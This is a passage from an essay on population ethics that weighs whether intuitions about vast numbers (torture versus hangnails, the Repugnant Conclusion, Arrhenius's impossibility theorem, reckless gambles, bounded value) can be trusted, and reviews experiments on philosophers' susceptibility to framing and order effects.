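Pummer's evidence for the second premise is how the comparison seems to him and to "many of us". He suggests that some of those who say they become slightly less confident may only be noticing that more hangnails are worse. That could be true even if the hangnails never became as bad as the torture. In any case, he offers the argument only to people whose confidence holds steady.

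The first premise looks weaker. Everyone is equally sure that Mount Everest outweighs 4 grains of sand and that it outweighs 128, yet enough sand would outweigh the mountain. Similarly, suppose the torture were exactly as bad as ten billion years' worth of hangnails. Then 128 years' worth would be only about one 78-millionth as bad, so nobody should be noticeably less confident that the torture is worse. Going from 4 to 128 takes five doublings, and five folds would leave Huemer's sheet of paper less than a millimetre thick.

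Pummer replies that we would presumably lose at least *some* confidence, however large the tipping point. Perhaps we would, but people who consult their intuitions can't be checking for a loss too small to notice.

A judge who ignored the number would also stay confident. Wiblin suggests that people who think about the World Cup picture one viewer and one man being electrocuted, and find that their reaction doesn't change as the number of viewers grows. Someone who always pictured one person with one hangnail would judge the torture worse every time, with complete confidence. So steady confidence could come from thinking that the number can't change the answer, or from failing to register the number.

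Pummer chose numbers like 128 because people can imagine them, but people's feelings may not grow in proportion to even familiar numbers. In the flood experiment, participants gave only slightly more money to save five people than to save one.

Mogensen objects that if people only ever pictured one person, they should see no reason to save five lives instead of one, or a trillion and one instead of a trillion. Yet most people would save the larger group. Wiblin replies that people can reason their way to these answers without picturing anyone, and this seems right. The larger group contains more of the same thing, so people only need to know which number is bigger. But the torture case also requires a sense of how much the extra hangnails should count.

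Researchers could ask the same people to compare two years of torture for one person with one year of equally intense torture for each of X others. As X grew, most people would presumably switch to thinking the second was worse. If they switched but their answers about hangnails never changed, this would show that they can take numbers into account when the pains are similar. Their answers about hangnails would then be better evidence of a real moral view, though the problem with the mountain of sand would remain.

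### The same method in reverse

Pummer considers an extrapolation that points toward the opposite conclusion. Ten thousand minute-long hangnails, about a week's worth, may seem worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 may seem worse than two seconds, and 30,000 worse than three. At the same rate, two years of torture would be less bad than about 1.2 million years' worth of hangnails, which is much less than the billions of years that the original case brought to mind.

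Pummer answers that many people lose confidence long before then, doubting that any number of hangnails could be worse than torture lasting minutes, hours or days. A victim might also find the sixtieth second of torture much worse than the first, because terror and exhaustion build up. But this only explains why the rate should rise. If each second of a two-year ordeal were a thousand times as bad as a second on its own, 1.2 billion years' worth of hangnails would still be worse.

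People who respond weakly to numbers would also lose confidence. Lengthening the torture from one second to a minute raises the number of hangnails from 10,000 to 600,000. If people's sense of how bad the hangnails are grew as slowly as payments for safer water did in Herrin, with an elasticity of 0.34, sixty times as many would seem only about four times as bad. A minute of torture may well seem more than four times as bad as a second, so the torture would seem worse relative to the hangnails than before, even if the true balance stayed the same.

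Huemer uses a similar method with pleasure, against philosophers who think that fifty years of ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure. A thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than a single second of ecstasy, and at that rate about 1.6 trillion years of mild pleasure would outweigh the fifty years. Huemer thinks we fail to see this because we can't grasp such a long time. His opponents can answer, as Pummer does about torture, that fifty years of ecstasy is more than a collection of separate seconds.

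So we can't tell from either extrapolation what we would think if we could imagine any number. Pummer is right that sceptics haven't shown that we would change our minds. But most of their case doesn't depend on that claim, since they only need to show that our current intuitions are poor evidence. Pummer himself concludes only that people with the intuition have some reason to think the torture is worse than any number of hangnails. He leaves open how strong that reason is compared with the arguments on the other side.

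### Do the experiments apply to philosophers' cases?

Mogensen argues that sceptics read too much into research on how people respond to numbers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says the small percentages in the bird questionnaires may have mattered more to respondents than the large numbers. In the wilderness study, people would pay about the same to protect one, two or three of the 57 areas. People have no trouble grasping the number three, so something other than difficulty with large numbers must explain their answers.

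This counts against the idea that large numbers are especially difficult, but it gives us little reason to trust intuitions about them. If people sometimes ignore the difference between one and three, we have more reason to worry about how they compare billions. Wiblin makes this point by calling himself a large number sceptic and defining "large" as two or more.

Mogensen's more important objection is that the most dramatic results come from separate evaluation, in which each person judges only one option, as the shoppers did in the bird study. Philosophers who consider the Repugnant Conclusion compare two worlds side by side, which is joint evaluation. This makes differences easier to notice, so their answers may be more reliable.

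Comparing populations side by side doesn't completely solve the problem. Participants in the experiment by Caviola and colleagues also did this, and their average rating still hardly changed as the larger population grew to a billion people. Some of them may have believed, after careful thought, that the extra people added little. But we can't assume that people who see both numbers give them the weight they think the numbers deserve.

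Mogensen also denies that people's diminishing sensitivity to extra lives establishes scepticism. One good reason is that concern can grow more and more slowly without ever reaching a limit. If someone's concern grew with the square root of the number of hangnails, it would take far more of them to outweigh the torture, but some number would still be enough. Diminishing sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself explain why people say that *no* number would be enough. In the interview, Mogensen says that sceptics would have a stronger case if researchers found an inappropriate upper bound on people's responses to very large numbers.

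He also considers evidence that a single victim moves people more than a group does. That bias could well affect judgments about Jones and the football fans, or about the torture and the hangnails. It doesn't seem to undermine the Repugnant Conclusion intuition, because neither world, with its billions of people, has a single person to focus on.

Mogensen also rejects two of the sceptics' favourite examples. One is Broome's suggestion that people resist the theory of evolution because they can't grasp how much time natural selection has had to work. Mogensen replies that creationists often argue about the age of the Earth, which would be pointless if they thought no amount of time could be enough for evolution. This is some evidence against Broome, though many creationists also have religious reasons to care about the Earth's age.

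Huemer's illustration is a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says that the Sun will burn out in five billion years, then relaxes when he learns that she didn't say five million. Mogensen thinks the joke depends on our attitude to time, since most people either ignore both dates as too distant or care equally about both. He says people easily notice the difference when time isn't involved. A war that killed five billion people would horrify him far more than one that killed five million. But Wiblin points out that the larger war would also be much more likely to kill the person imagining it. Five billion deaths are also easy to think of as most of humanity, while 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ future lives have no such familiar comparison.

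Mogensen finds the case for large number scepticism inconclusive and encourages more direct research. This is a fair reading of the experiments, which mostly studied donations and public programmes. But a lack of proof that the intuitions are unreliable doesn't show that they are reliable, and the population ratings give some reason to doubt that they are.

### How many people, and how good are their lives?

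The Repugnant Conclusion requires people to imagine both a barely good life and an enormous population, and they can get either wrong. Huemer points out that we might easily mistake a life at a welfare level of −1 for one at +2, because a realistic life mixes many goods and bads that are hard to weigh. Even a simple life of constant mild pleasure may strike us as bad, because we imagine being bored by it.

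To see the effect of each mistake, suppose a judge ranks worlds by the earlier formula, average welfare multiplied by nᵉ, where e is the scope elasticity. Lives in one world are at +100. Lives in a larger world are at +1, but the judge imagines them at level w, which may be higher or lower. The judge will rank the two worlds equally if the larger one has (100 ÷ w)^(1/e) times as many people.

| Imagined level of the lives | Counts everyone fully (e = 1) | Responds as in Herrin (e = 0.34) | Responds as to the imaginary civilisations (e = 0.08) |
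|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 times | about 870 times | about 3 × 10¹² times |
| +1 | 100 times | about 760,000 times | 10²⁵ times |
| 0 or below | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If everyone counts equally, people who respond weakly to numbers undervalue the larger world. They would still prefer it if its population were large enough, although someone who would need 10²⁵ times as many people might understandably say that no number was enough. But if they mistakenly imagine the lives as slightly bad, no number can be enough, because each extra person will seem to make the world worse. A small mistake about the quality of the lives can therefore distort the answer more than a very large mistake about their number.

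Mistakes about size also affect how people see suffering. Someone who can't grasp 10¹⁸ barely good lives will probably underestimate how bad 10¹⁸ miserable ones would be. A sceptic who wants to correct people's judgments of huge happy populations should be willing to do the same for huge unhappy ones.

People could overestimate or underestimate the quality of the lives they imagine. Torbjörn Tännsjö, another philosopher on Pummer's list, argues that even privileged people today typically have lives only barely worth living. If so, most readers imagine such lives as much worse than they are, and the Repugnant Conclusion describes a vast population of people about as well off as those readers. Petersen objects that this argument relies on a controversial claim about privileged people and works only for some meanings of "barely worth living".

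The economist Partha Dasgupta and the philosopher Clark Wolf propose a different way to find the threshold, which is to imagine creating a person and consider only how well that person's life would go. Dasgupta thinks this puts the threshold well above the World Bank's poverty lines. But billions of people have lived near those lines, and one could reasonably think that many of their lives were worth creating. If careful people can place the threshold so differently, the phrase "barely worth living" is too unclear for readers to know what to imagine. They may find the conclusion repugnant because they picture misery, or acceptable because they picture an ordinary comfortable life.

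This can't fully explain people's resistance, though. On average, participants in the population experiment also turned down a billion people at +50, whose lives were much better than barely worth living.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, argues that extreme trade-offs, not large numbers as such, lead our intuitions astray. This explanation also covers small cases. Anyone can picture 2,000 people, but many would still prefer ten lives at +100 to 2,000 lives at +1. Broome's doubts about intuitions involving tens of billions of people don't explain that preference.

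In a student essay, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, Jacobsson (2019) replies that Gustafsson also has to explain why people's judgments are so systematic. If extreme trade-offs simply confused people, we would expect some to favour the small excellent world and others the huge one, but most philosophers lean the same way. A sceptic therefore needs a bias that pushes judgments in one direction. Huemer's suggestion that people choose the world they would prefer to live in is a good candidate, because this bias would work at any population size and always favour the world with the better lives.

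### Judgments that both sides can accept

Sceptics and their critics agree about comparisons in which one side has more of the same thing. Seven billion hangnails are worse than 100,000, and saving a trillion and one people is better than saving a trillion. They can also agree on the arithmetic, such as how many minutes there are in a billion years. Huemer and Pummer still disagree about whether any number of hangnails could outweigh torture.

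Pummer argues that sceptics should also accept that two years of torture is worse than 128 years of hangnails, because people can imagine both. This is reasonable, as long as nobody treats this judgment as evidence about billions of years. A sceptic can equally trust the judgment that a week of hangnails is worse than a second of torture.

General principles are harder to classify. Broome and Huemer both rely on them for cases too large to imagine, and a person can understand that more pain is worse without picturing every amount of it. But a principle may seem obvious only because people test it on small, familiar examples. Anyone who distrusts intuitions about 10¹⁸ people should ask whether a principle still seems as compelling once its consequences for 10¹⁸ people are clear.

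The main disagreement is about how to weigh a huge number of small goods or harms against fewer large ones. Broome would settle this by theory rather than intuition. Pummer thinks intuition gives some support to the view that no number of minor harms can outweigh certain serious ones. Mogensen thinks nobody has yet shown such intuitions to be untrustworthy.

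## Can one consistent ranking respect all of these intuitions?

Even someone who trusts their grasp of large numbers and every intuition they have about vast populations can't build a theory that fits all of those intuitions, because some of the most attractive ones contradict each other. Better surveys would not solve this problem, and might only make the contradictions clearer.

### From excellent lives to barely good ones

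Parfit's mere addition paradox is the best-known example. It starts with ten billion people at +100. We then add 990 billion people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living but still good. The original ten billion are as happy as before, so it is hard to see how the addition could make the world worse.

In the next step, everybody moves to +2. The original ten billion lose 98 points each, while the other 990 billion gain one point each, so the average rises slightly, from 1.99 to 2. More welfare, shared more equally among the same number of people, seems like an improvement. But the world now contains a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. If both steps were acceptable, this world is no worse than the world of ten billion excellent lives.

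Anyone who finds the fall from +100 to +2 too drastic can make it in smaller steps. Each round doubles the population by adding people who are half as well off as those already there, then puts everyone at 80 per cent of the higher level. The better-off half lose a fifth of their welfare, which is less than the other half gain. After 21 rounds, the ten billion people at +100 have become about 2 × 10¹⁶ people at +0.9.

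Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the four claims that clash:

- Adding good lives, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a world worse.
- If two populations are the same size, the one with a higher average and more equality is better.
- Rankings are transitive, so a population that is better than a second one must also be better than anything the second one is better than.
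- The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng formally proved in 1989 that these claims conflict. *Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, summarises his result as showing that any plausible ranking must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or violate one of the first two claims.

Caviola and colleagues found the same conflicting intuitions in their surveys. On average, participants welcomed an extra happy person and preferred the higher average when totals were equal, but they also preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50. Each study had different participants, so we can't tell how many individuals contradicted themselves. Those who disliked very large civilisations might also say that adding 990 billion good lives *would* make the world worse.

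### Arrhenius's five conditions

One could escape the paradox by denying that adding good lives is always harmless, or by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011) proves in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that neither is enough, because weaker claims lead to a similar contradiction.

To do this, he uses what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a population made up of terrible lives and a huge number of barely good ones is better than an excellent population. On the total view, for example, a world of ten billion people at +100 is worse than one with ten billion people at −100 and three trillion at +1, because total welfare is one trillion in the first and two trillion in the second. Someone could accept the original Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, perhaps because they give extra weight to suffering.

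Arrhenius shows that no transitive ranking satisfies all five of the conditions below. The last column assumes that any two populations can be compared.

| Condition | What it requires | Cost of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. | A world where everyone is better off might be no better. |
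| General Non-Extreme Priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is worth a slight loss to one other person. | A slight loss to one person could outweigh excellent lives for any number of others. |
| Non-Elitism | Making one well-off person slightly worse off is worth it if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level. | A slight gain for one well-off person could outweigh larger gains for any number of people below them. |
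| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of terrible lives is so bad that adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding them. | Adding good lives could be worse than adding any amount of misery one cares to name. |
| Weak Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. | Terrible lives plus enough barely good ones could be a better addition than any number of excellent lives. |

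The total view fails Weak Quality Addition. The average view fails Weak Non-Sadism. If ten billion people are at +100, adding a million people at −100 lowers the average to about 99.98, while adding ten billion people at +50 lowers it to 75. On the average view, adding a million terrible lives is therefore better than adding ten billion good ones. The flattening formula g(n) has the same problem because it multiplies by the average.

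Part of Arrhenius's proof repeats small trade-offs until they add up to large ones. This works only if a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life down to a barely good one. Tarsney and Thomas point out that a theory can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and its sadistic counterpart by treating some levels of welfare as infinitely more important than others. Pummer's intuition about torture and hangnails suggests a view like this. But a long series of pains could lead from torture down to a hangnail, each slightly milder than the last. If no number of hangnails is as bad as the torture, then the series must include a pain that no number of slightly milder pains could match.

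Perhaps there is such a break, since nobody understands the structure of welfare very well. But a similar paradox arises for probabilities, and a natural break between high and low probabilities is harder to believe in.

### A thousand good bets

Suppose we can have ten billion excellent lives for certain. Someone offers us a 99 per cent chance of 100 billion instead, with no lives at all if we lose. We would have ten times as much to gain for very little extra risk, so the swap looks attractive. The next offer again multiplies the number of lives by ten and the chance by 0.99, and so does every offer after that. By the thousandth swap, the prize is 10¹⁰¹⁰ lives, but the chance of getting it is

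0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. Each swap looked like an improvement, yet together they exchanged ten billion excellent lives for almost certainly nothing.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells this as a story about a dying person whom God has given one more year of life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who ranks gambles must accept every trade in some series like this, refuse at least one, or give up transitivity.

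They call accepting every step "recklessness." Anyone who holds the total view and ranks gambles by their average payoff has to be reckless about creating good lives, since each swap above multiplies the average payoff by 9.9. Recklessness may be less unreasonable than it sounds, because our reaction against it might come from failing to grasp how large the prizes are.

But recklessness also leads to stranger results. A gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, even though every prize is finite. Someone who goes by averages must therefore rank the gamble above every one of its possible prizes, and would give up whatever prize they won to play again.

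Reckless people would also value any chance of an infinite payoff above any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a wonderful utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to get infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably choose the research and continue it even as they become increasingly certain that it will fail.

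Someone who gives up transitivity can say that every swap was an improvement and that ten billion lives for certain are still better than the final gamble. This fits most people's reactions best. But a person or AI system that acted on these judgments would pay a little for each of the thousand swaps, then pay again to return to the original ten billion, losing all the payments for no gain. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think the problems with the alternatives make it fair to take the idea more seriously.

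### A ceiling on value

The remaining choice is to refuse a swap. A bounded value function, such as the flattening formula g(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/10¹²), gives a reason to refuse, because total value never passes a ceiling. If everyone has the same level of welfare and we ignore the people who have already lived, someone who ranks the gambles by g(n) times the chance of winning will make four swaps, reaching a 96.1 per cent chance of 10¹⁴ lives. They will refuse the fifth, a 95.1 per cent chance of 10¹⁵ lives, and would refuse it for *any* larger number of lives. This is because 10¹⁴ lives already provide so much of the possible value that the 1 per cent fall in the chance of winning outweighs any further gain.

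Economists and philosophers have also suggested ceilings to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Pivato reports in *Rank-additive Population Axiology* that Tyler Cowen compared it to the endless gamble above. In both, one dimension of value (the quality of each life, or the chance of the prize) shrinks almost to nothing while another grows without limit. Cowen proposed limiting how much any one dimension can contribute. Theodore Sider had already devised a theory with such a limit, but he knew that it favoured the better off over the worse off and offered it only as a counterexample to someone else's conjecture.

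Ceilings also make the value of what we do depend on people we can't affect. Under the formula above, creating ten billion excellent lives in an empty universe adds about ten billion units of value. If 10¹⁵ people already live equally good lives in distant galaxies, creating the same ten billion lives adds only about 10,000, a million times less. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be trivial because things went well in a remote galaxy long ago.

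They also describe a coin toss for someone whose life would be close to the ceiling on value after 10¹⁰ more happy years. One option gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If value has a ceiling, the extra second can outweigh all the extra years, even though heads and tails are equally likely. So the problem isn't confined to tiny probabilities.

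A ceiling on value doesn't always stop people from chasing unlikely outcomes either. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia have good evidence that the past was wonderful but can't quite rule out that somebody falsified the records. If the past was wonderful, the world is already near the ceiling, and people can add hardly anything to its value. An action that helps a few people only if the records were falsified may therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive only if they weren't.

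A ceiling on good also leaves open how to count suffering. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because many came before it. But suppose we limit only the good, so that happy lives add g(n) and each terrible life subtracts one unit. A trillion terrible lives would then outweigh any number of happy ones. In a future of 10¹⁸ people, that is one person in a million. Some people might welcome this, given how much suffering counted in the surveys, but I doubt many would go this far.

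### When the rest of the universe counts

The average view makes our choices depend on distant people as well, and this can make it behave much more like the total view than one would expect. Suppose N people will exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of a. If we add n people with welfare w, the new average is (Na + nw) ÷ (N + n), so it has changed by

n(w − a) ÷ (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, the bottom of the fraction hardly changes as n grows, so the effect on the average is almost proportional to the number of people we add.

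For example, suppose the new people are 50 points better off than the existing average. If the only others who count are the 120 billion humans born so far, adding 10¹⁶ people raises the average by almost 50 points, and so does adding 10¹⁸. If there are 10²⁰ others instead, adding 10¹⁶ people raises the average by 0.005 points, while adding 10¹⁸ raises it by 0.495, or 99 times as much.

A background population that large may be realistic. Tarsney and Thomas estimate very conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. If life exists throughout the universe, at least 99 per cent of it is probably beyond our reach.

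They prove that, as the background grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view. This is like the total view, except that adding someone improves the world only if their welfare is above a certain level, here the background average. They prove similar results for theories like g(n) and for many egalitarian theories. The main exception is a theory on which people count for rapidly less the better off they are relative to everyone else. On that theory, adding one superb life slightly below the best in the background can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it.

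On the average view, the value of survival depends heavily on the size of the background population. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, the ten billion people alive today have an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people will have an average of 2 if we avoid a catastrophe that has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Any background population has an average welfare of 0. With no background population, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, the reduction that Bostrom considered, would justify giving up only two parts in a hundred million of today's welfare. With a background population of 10²⁰, it would justify giving up about a fifth.

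This doesn't show that the value of a world is the sum of what each person contributes. It also doesn't show that survival is good, because if the background average were above 2, avoiding the catastrophe would make the world worse on the average view. Nobody knows that average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest it may be slightly below zero if the background is mostly small wild animals, and could be almost anything if it is mostly advanced alien civilisations.

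The size of the effect also depends on whom we count. If we weight mammals by their lifespan and number of brain cells, the background falls to about 10¹³. The same cut in risk would then be worth only 0.004 per cent of today's welfare. We could also count only the people and animals our choices might affect. But Tarsney and Thomas describe two people living at different times who both follow this rule and know all the facts, yet end up with a result that each thinks is worse than one they could have had.

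I suspect very few survey participants who preferred a higher average were thinking about prehistoric animals. An AI developer who turned their answers into an average view and let the system apply it to every creature that has ever lived could end up with priorities they had never considered.

The average view also loses much of its appeal as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If 10²⁰ other people exist with an average welfare of 0, adding ten trillion people at +1 raises the average about ten times as much as adding ten billion people at +100. So on the average view, adding a huge number of barely good lives can be better than adding fewer, much better lives, even though the barely good lives by themselves would make the worse world.

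### Does a theory have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?

Twenty-nine researchers, including Broome, Greaves, Spears and Tarsney, agree in the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it is desirable.

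Their reasons vary, and some of them reject the reasons others give. Some distrust the intuition, while others see the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion. Some point out that the average view has similar consequences when we add people to an existing population. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough to test theories with. The statement also notes that Parfit changed his mind late in his career. He called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

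Another reason they give is that such an enormous population may never be possible, so theories that disagree about it may agree on every real choice. This is reasonable for most present-day policy, but less reassuring for an AI system that might help decide whether humanity settles other galaxies, where populations of 10³⁶ or more are possible.

The statement removes one common reason for rejecting the total view, but it doesn't resolve Arrhenius's theorem, whose five conditions don't include avoiding the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts that conclusion still has to give up one of the five. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, think the theorems should leave any honest enquirer unsure which theory is right.

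### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Perhaps some populations can't be compared, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The mere addition steps show only that a trillion people at +2 are *not worse* than ten billion at +100. If these two populations can't be compared, we can accept both steps and still deny that the larger one is better.

Such gaps don't refute Arrhenius, who assumes that rankings are transitive but allows them to be incomplete. They do make some of the counterintuitive conclusions easier to accept. For instance, someone could say that neither adding barely good lives nor adding terrible ones is at least as good as the other, which is odd but less odd than saying that adding the barely good lives is worse.

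A ranking with gaps also doesn't settle what an AI system should do when it faces options that can't be compared. Suppose its designers let it choose any option that isn't worse than the present one. It could swap ten billion people at +100 for a trillion at +2, since the two can't be compared. If a trillion people at +2 also can't be compared with ten billion at +99, it could then swap again. Both swaps would follow the rule, but the world would end up with the same number of people as at the start, all of them worse off.

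## Do moral philosophers and other experts judge better?

Anyone who designs a value target must give up at least one of Arrhenius's five conditions, and it seems natural to let people who have studied the problem for years choose which. When experiments show that irrelevant details sway the public's moral judgments, philosophers similarly reply that the experiments tested amateurs, and that nobody settles questions in physics by polling amateurs. They call this the expertise defence.

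A comment under *the psychology of population ethics* on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the defence to surveys about populations. The commenter thinks the average person's views are inconsistent, and that philosophers could discount them even if they were consistent, because most people don't know the literature. But philosophers and the public both find Arrhenius's conditions appealing, and those conditions also contradict each other. Experts differ from other people mainly in knowing about the contradiction.

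### What an expert could be good at

An expert on vast futures might know more of the facts, such as how long the Earth will stay habitable, or be more comfortable with large numbers. Philosophers are more likely to know the standard cases and to be good at assessing arguments. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites earlier research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In another study, philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than schoolteachers did. However, a person can be very good at finding gaps in arguments about 10¹⁸ lives without having better intuitions about what those lives are worth.

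Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes two ways in which experts' intuitions could be better than other people's. They could be far more accurate, like those of an international chess master, who loses to an average club player in only about six games out of a thousand. Or experts could judge much like other people but be less influenced by how cases are worded and ordered.

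Moral philosophers don't get the kind of feedback that helps chess players become experts. Chess players study thousands of positions over many years and learn promptly and reliably from stronger players or computers which moves were mistakes. If a philosophy student says that a trillion barely good lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones, a teacher can explain what else the student would then have to accept, but nobody can look up the answer. The student mostly learns what other philosophers think. Philosophers also rarely find out whether the order of the cases influenced them, so it's hard to see how they would have learned to resist that influence.

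People can practise some of the skills involved, such as placing large numbers on a line or multiplying populations by welfare levels, and check their answers. We therefore have more reason to trust experts about how many lives a future contains than about how much those lives matter.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority nevertheless thought that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagreed about what it consists of. Philosophers are also not neutral judges of this question.

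### The same cases in a different order

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the expertise defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this with pairs of familiar cases. In one pair, a bystander saves five people from a runaway trolley, in the first case by switching it onto a track where it kills one person, and in the second by pushing a heavy person in front of it.

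When the pushing case came first, 73 per cent of philosophers rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 54 per cent when the switching case came first. The figures were 71 and 55 per cent for other academics, and 75 and 50 per cent for 91 people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics.

In their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist being influenced by the order of the cases. They recruited 497 philosophers, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if someone described the case differently, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order seemed to influence them just as much.

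Across all participants, the switching case scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after the push case, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). People who had just condemned the push apparently felt they should judge the switch more harshly. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's.

Forty per cent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the principle usually used to explain it, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. Neither group was noticeably harder to influence. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when switching came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. There were 99 specialists, so their larger shift could be due to chance. With groups this small, the study could also have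 missed a modest benefit of expertise.

### "Saved" or "die"

The same participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people and two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

| Group | Chose the gamble when the options mentioned people saved | Chose the gamble when the options mentioned people dying |
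|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other people with graduate degrees | 43% | 83% |

The wording changed philosophers' choices slightly more than other people's, although the difference was not statistically significant. The 13 per cent of philosophers who said they were experts on this effect were apparently no better at resisting it. Professionals in other fields don't seem to do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the effect than college students.

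The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these answers may be rational. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, the certain option does look better in that version. It looks worse when described by the number who will die, because that number would also be a minimum. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave everyone a second problem of the same kind with the opposite wording, and answers to it shifted towards those typical of the first problem's wording. Mandel's explanation doesn't predict that shift. Experts who knew the classic experiment would presumably have realised that the numbers were exact.

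The result is also limited because both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who thought them equally good could let the wording decide without picking a worse option, so the experiment doesn't show that a philosopher would let hundreds of people die because of the wording. But many choices about vast futures are also close calls for the people making them, and wording could easily sway those too, including whether to give up ten billion certain lives for a tiny chance of 10¹⁸.

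### Where philosophers have an advantage

The best evidence in philosophers' favour comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2022), which tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five well-known biases. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed. The ending significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'.

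Philosophers were also less affected by the wording of a disease problem, but it still clearly influenced them. Across all five cases, wording had a somewhat smaller effect on philosophers than on laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers acknowledged that after a correction for testing several biases at once, the philosophers' advantage would remain significant in the disease case but not in the shark case.

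| What changed | Effect on philosophers |
|---|---|
| Order of trolley cases (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | about as large as on others |
| "Saved" or "die" in the disease problem (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | about as large as on others |
| "Saved" or "die" in a similar problem (Horvath and Wiegmann) | smaller, but still significant |
| "Saved" or "killed" in the shark case (Horvath and Wiegmann) | not significant, unlike on laypeople |
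| Mental accounting, and a decoy option added to a choice (Horvath and Wiegmann) | no significant difference from laypeople |
| Four extra options in the pushing case (Horvath) | significant for ethicists but not for laypeople |

The last row comes from an experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020). Some participants first saw the usual choice between pushing someone and doing nothing, while others first saw the same two options along with four more. The extra options changed ethicists' judgments of the original two. Ethicists were also just as susceptible to order effects as laypeople.

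Two early findings that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' moral judgments have not held up. Tobia and colleagues reported that philosophers, like other people, judged the same actions differently when they were described in the first person rather than the third. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group. In a separate 2013 study, Tobia, Chapman and Stich reported that the smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, but Horvath notes that such priming studies have generally failed to replicate.

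Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may need to worry less about a few cases and biases, but that only experiments can show which ones. This seems right, and it limits how much an AI developer could rely on a panel of ethicists. To know whether the panel's judgments about a question were more stable than the public's, the developer would have to test both groups on it.

None of these experiments involved astronomical numbers. The disease threatened 800 people, and the trolley cases involved about six. The researchers changed the order, the wording or the available options, but they didn't test whether philosophers' valuations rose in proportion to the number of lives. So we don't know whether philosophers have a higher scope elasticity than the shoppers who valued the birds, or whether they feel the difference between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ lives any more than the shoppers would.

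Philosophers would probably understand the question better. Many participants in the population experiments by Caviola and colleagues couldn't work out total welfare, but people who work on population ethics make such calculations regularly. They would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so their answers would be easier to interpret, even if their intuitions about barely good lives were no more reliable than anyone else's.

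### Judging one case or building a theory

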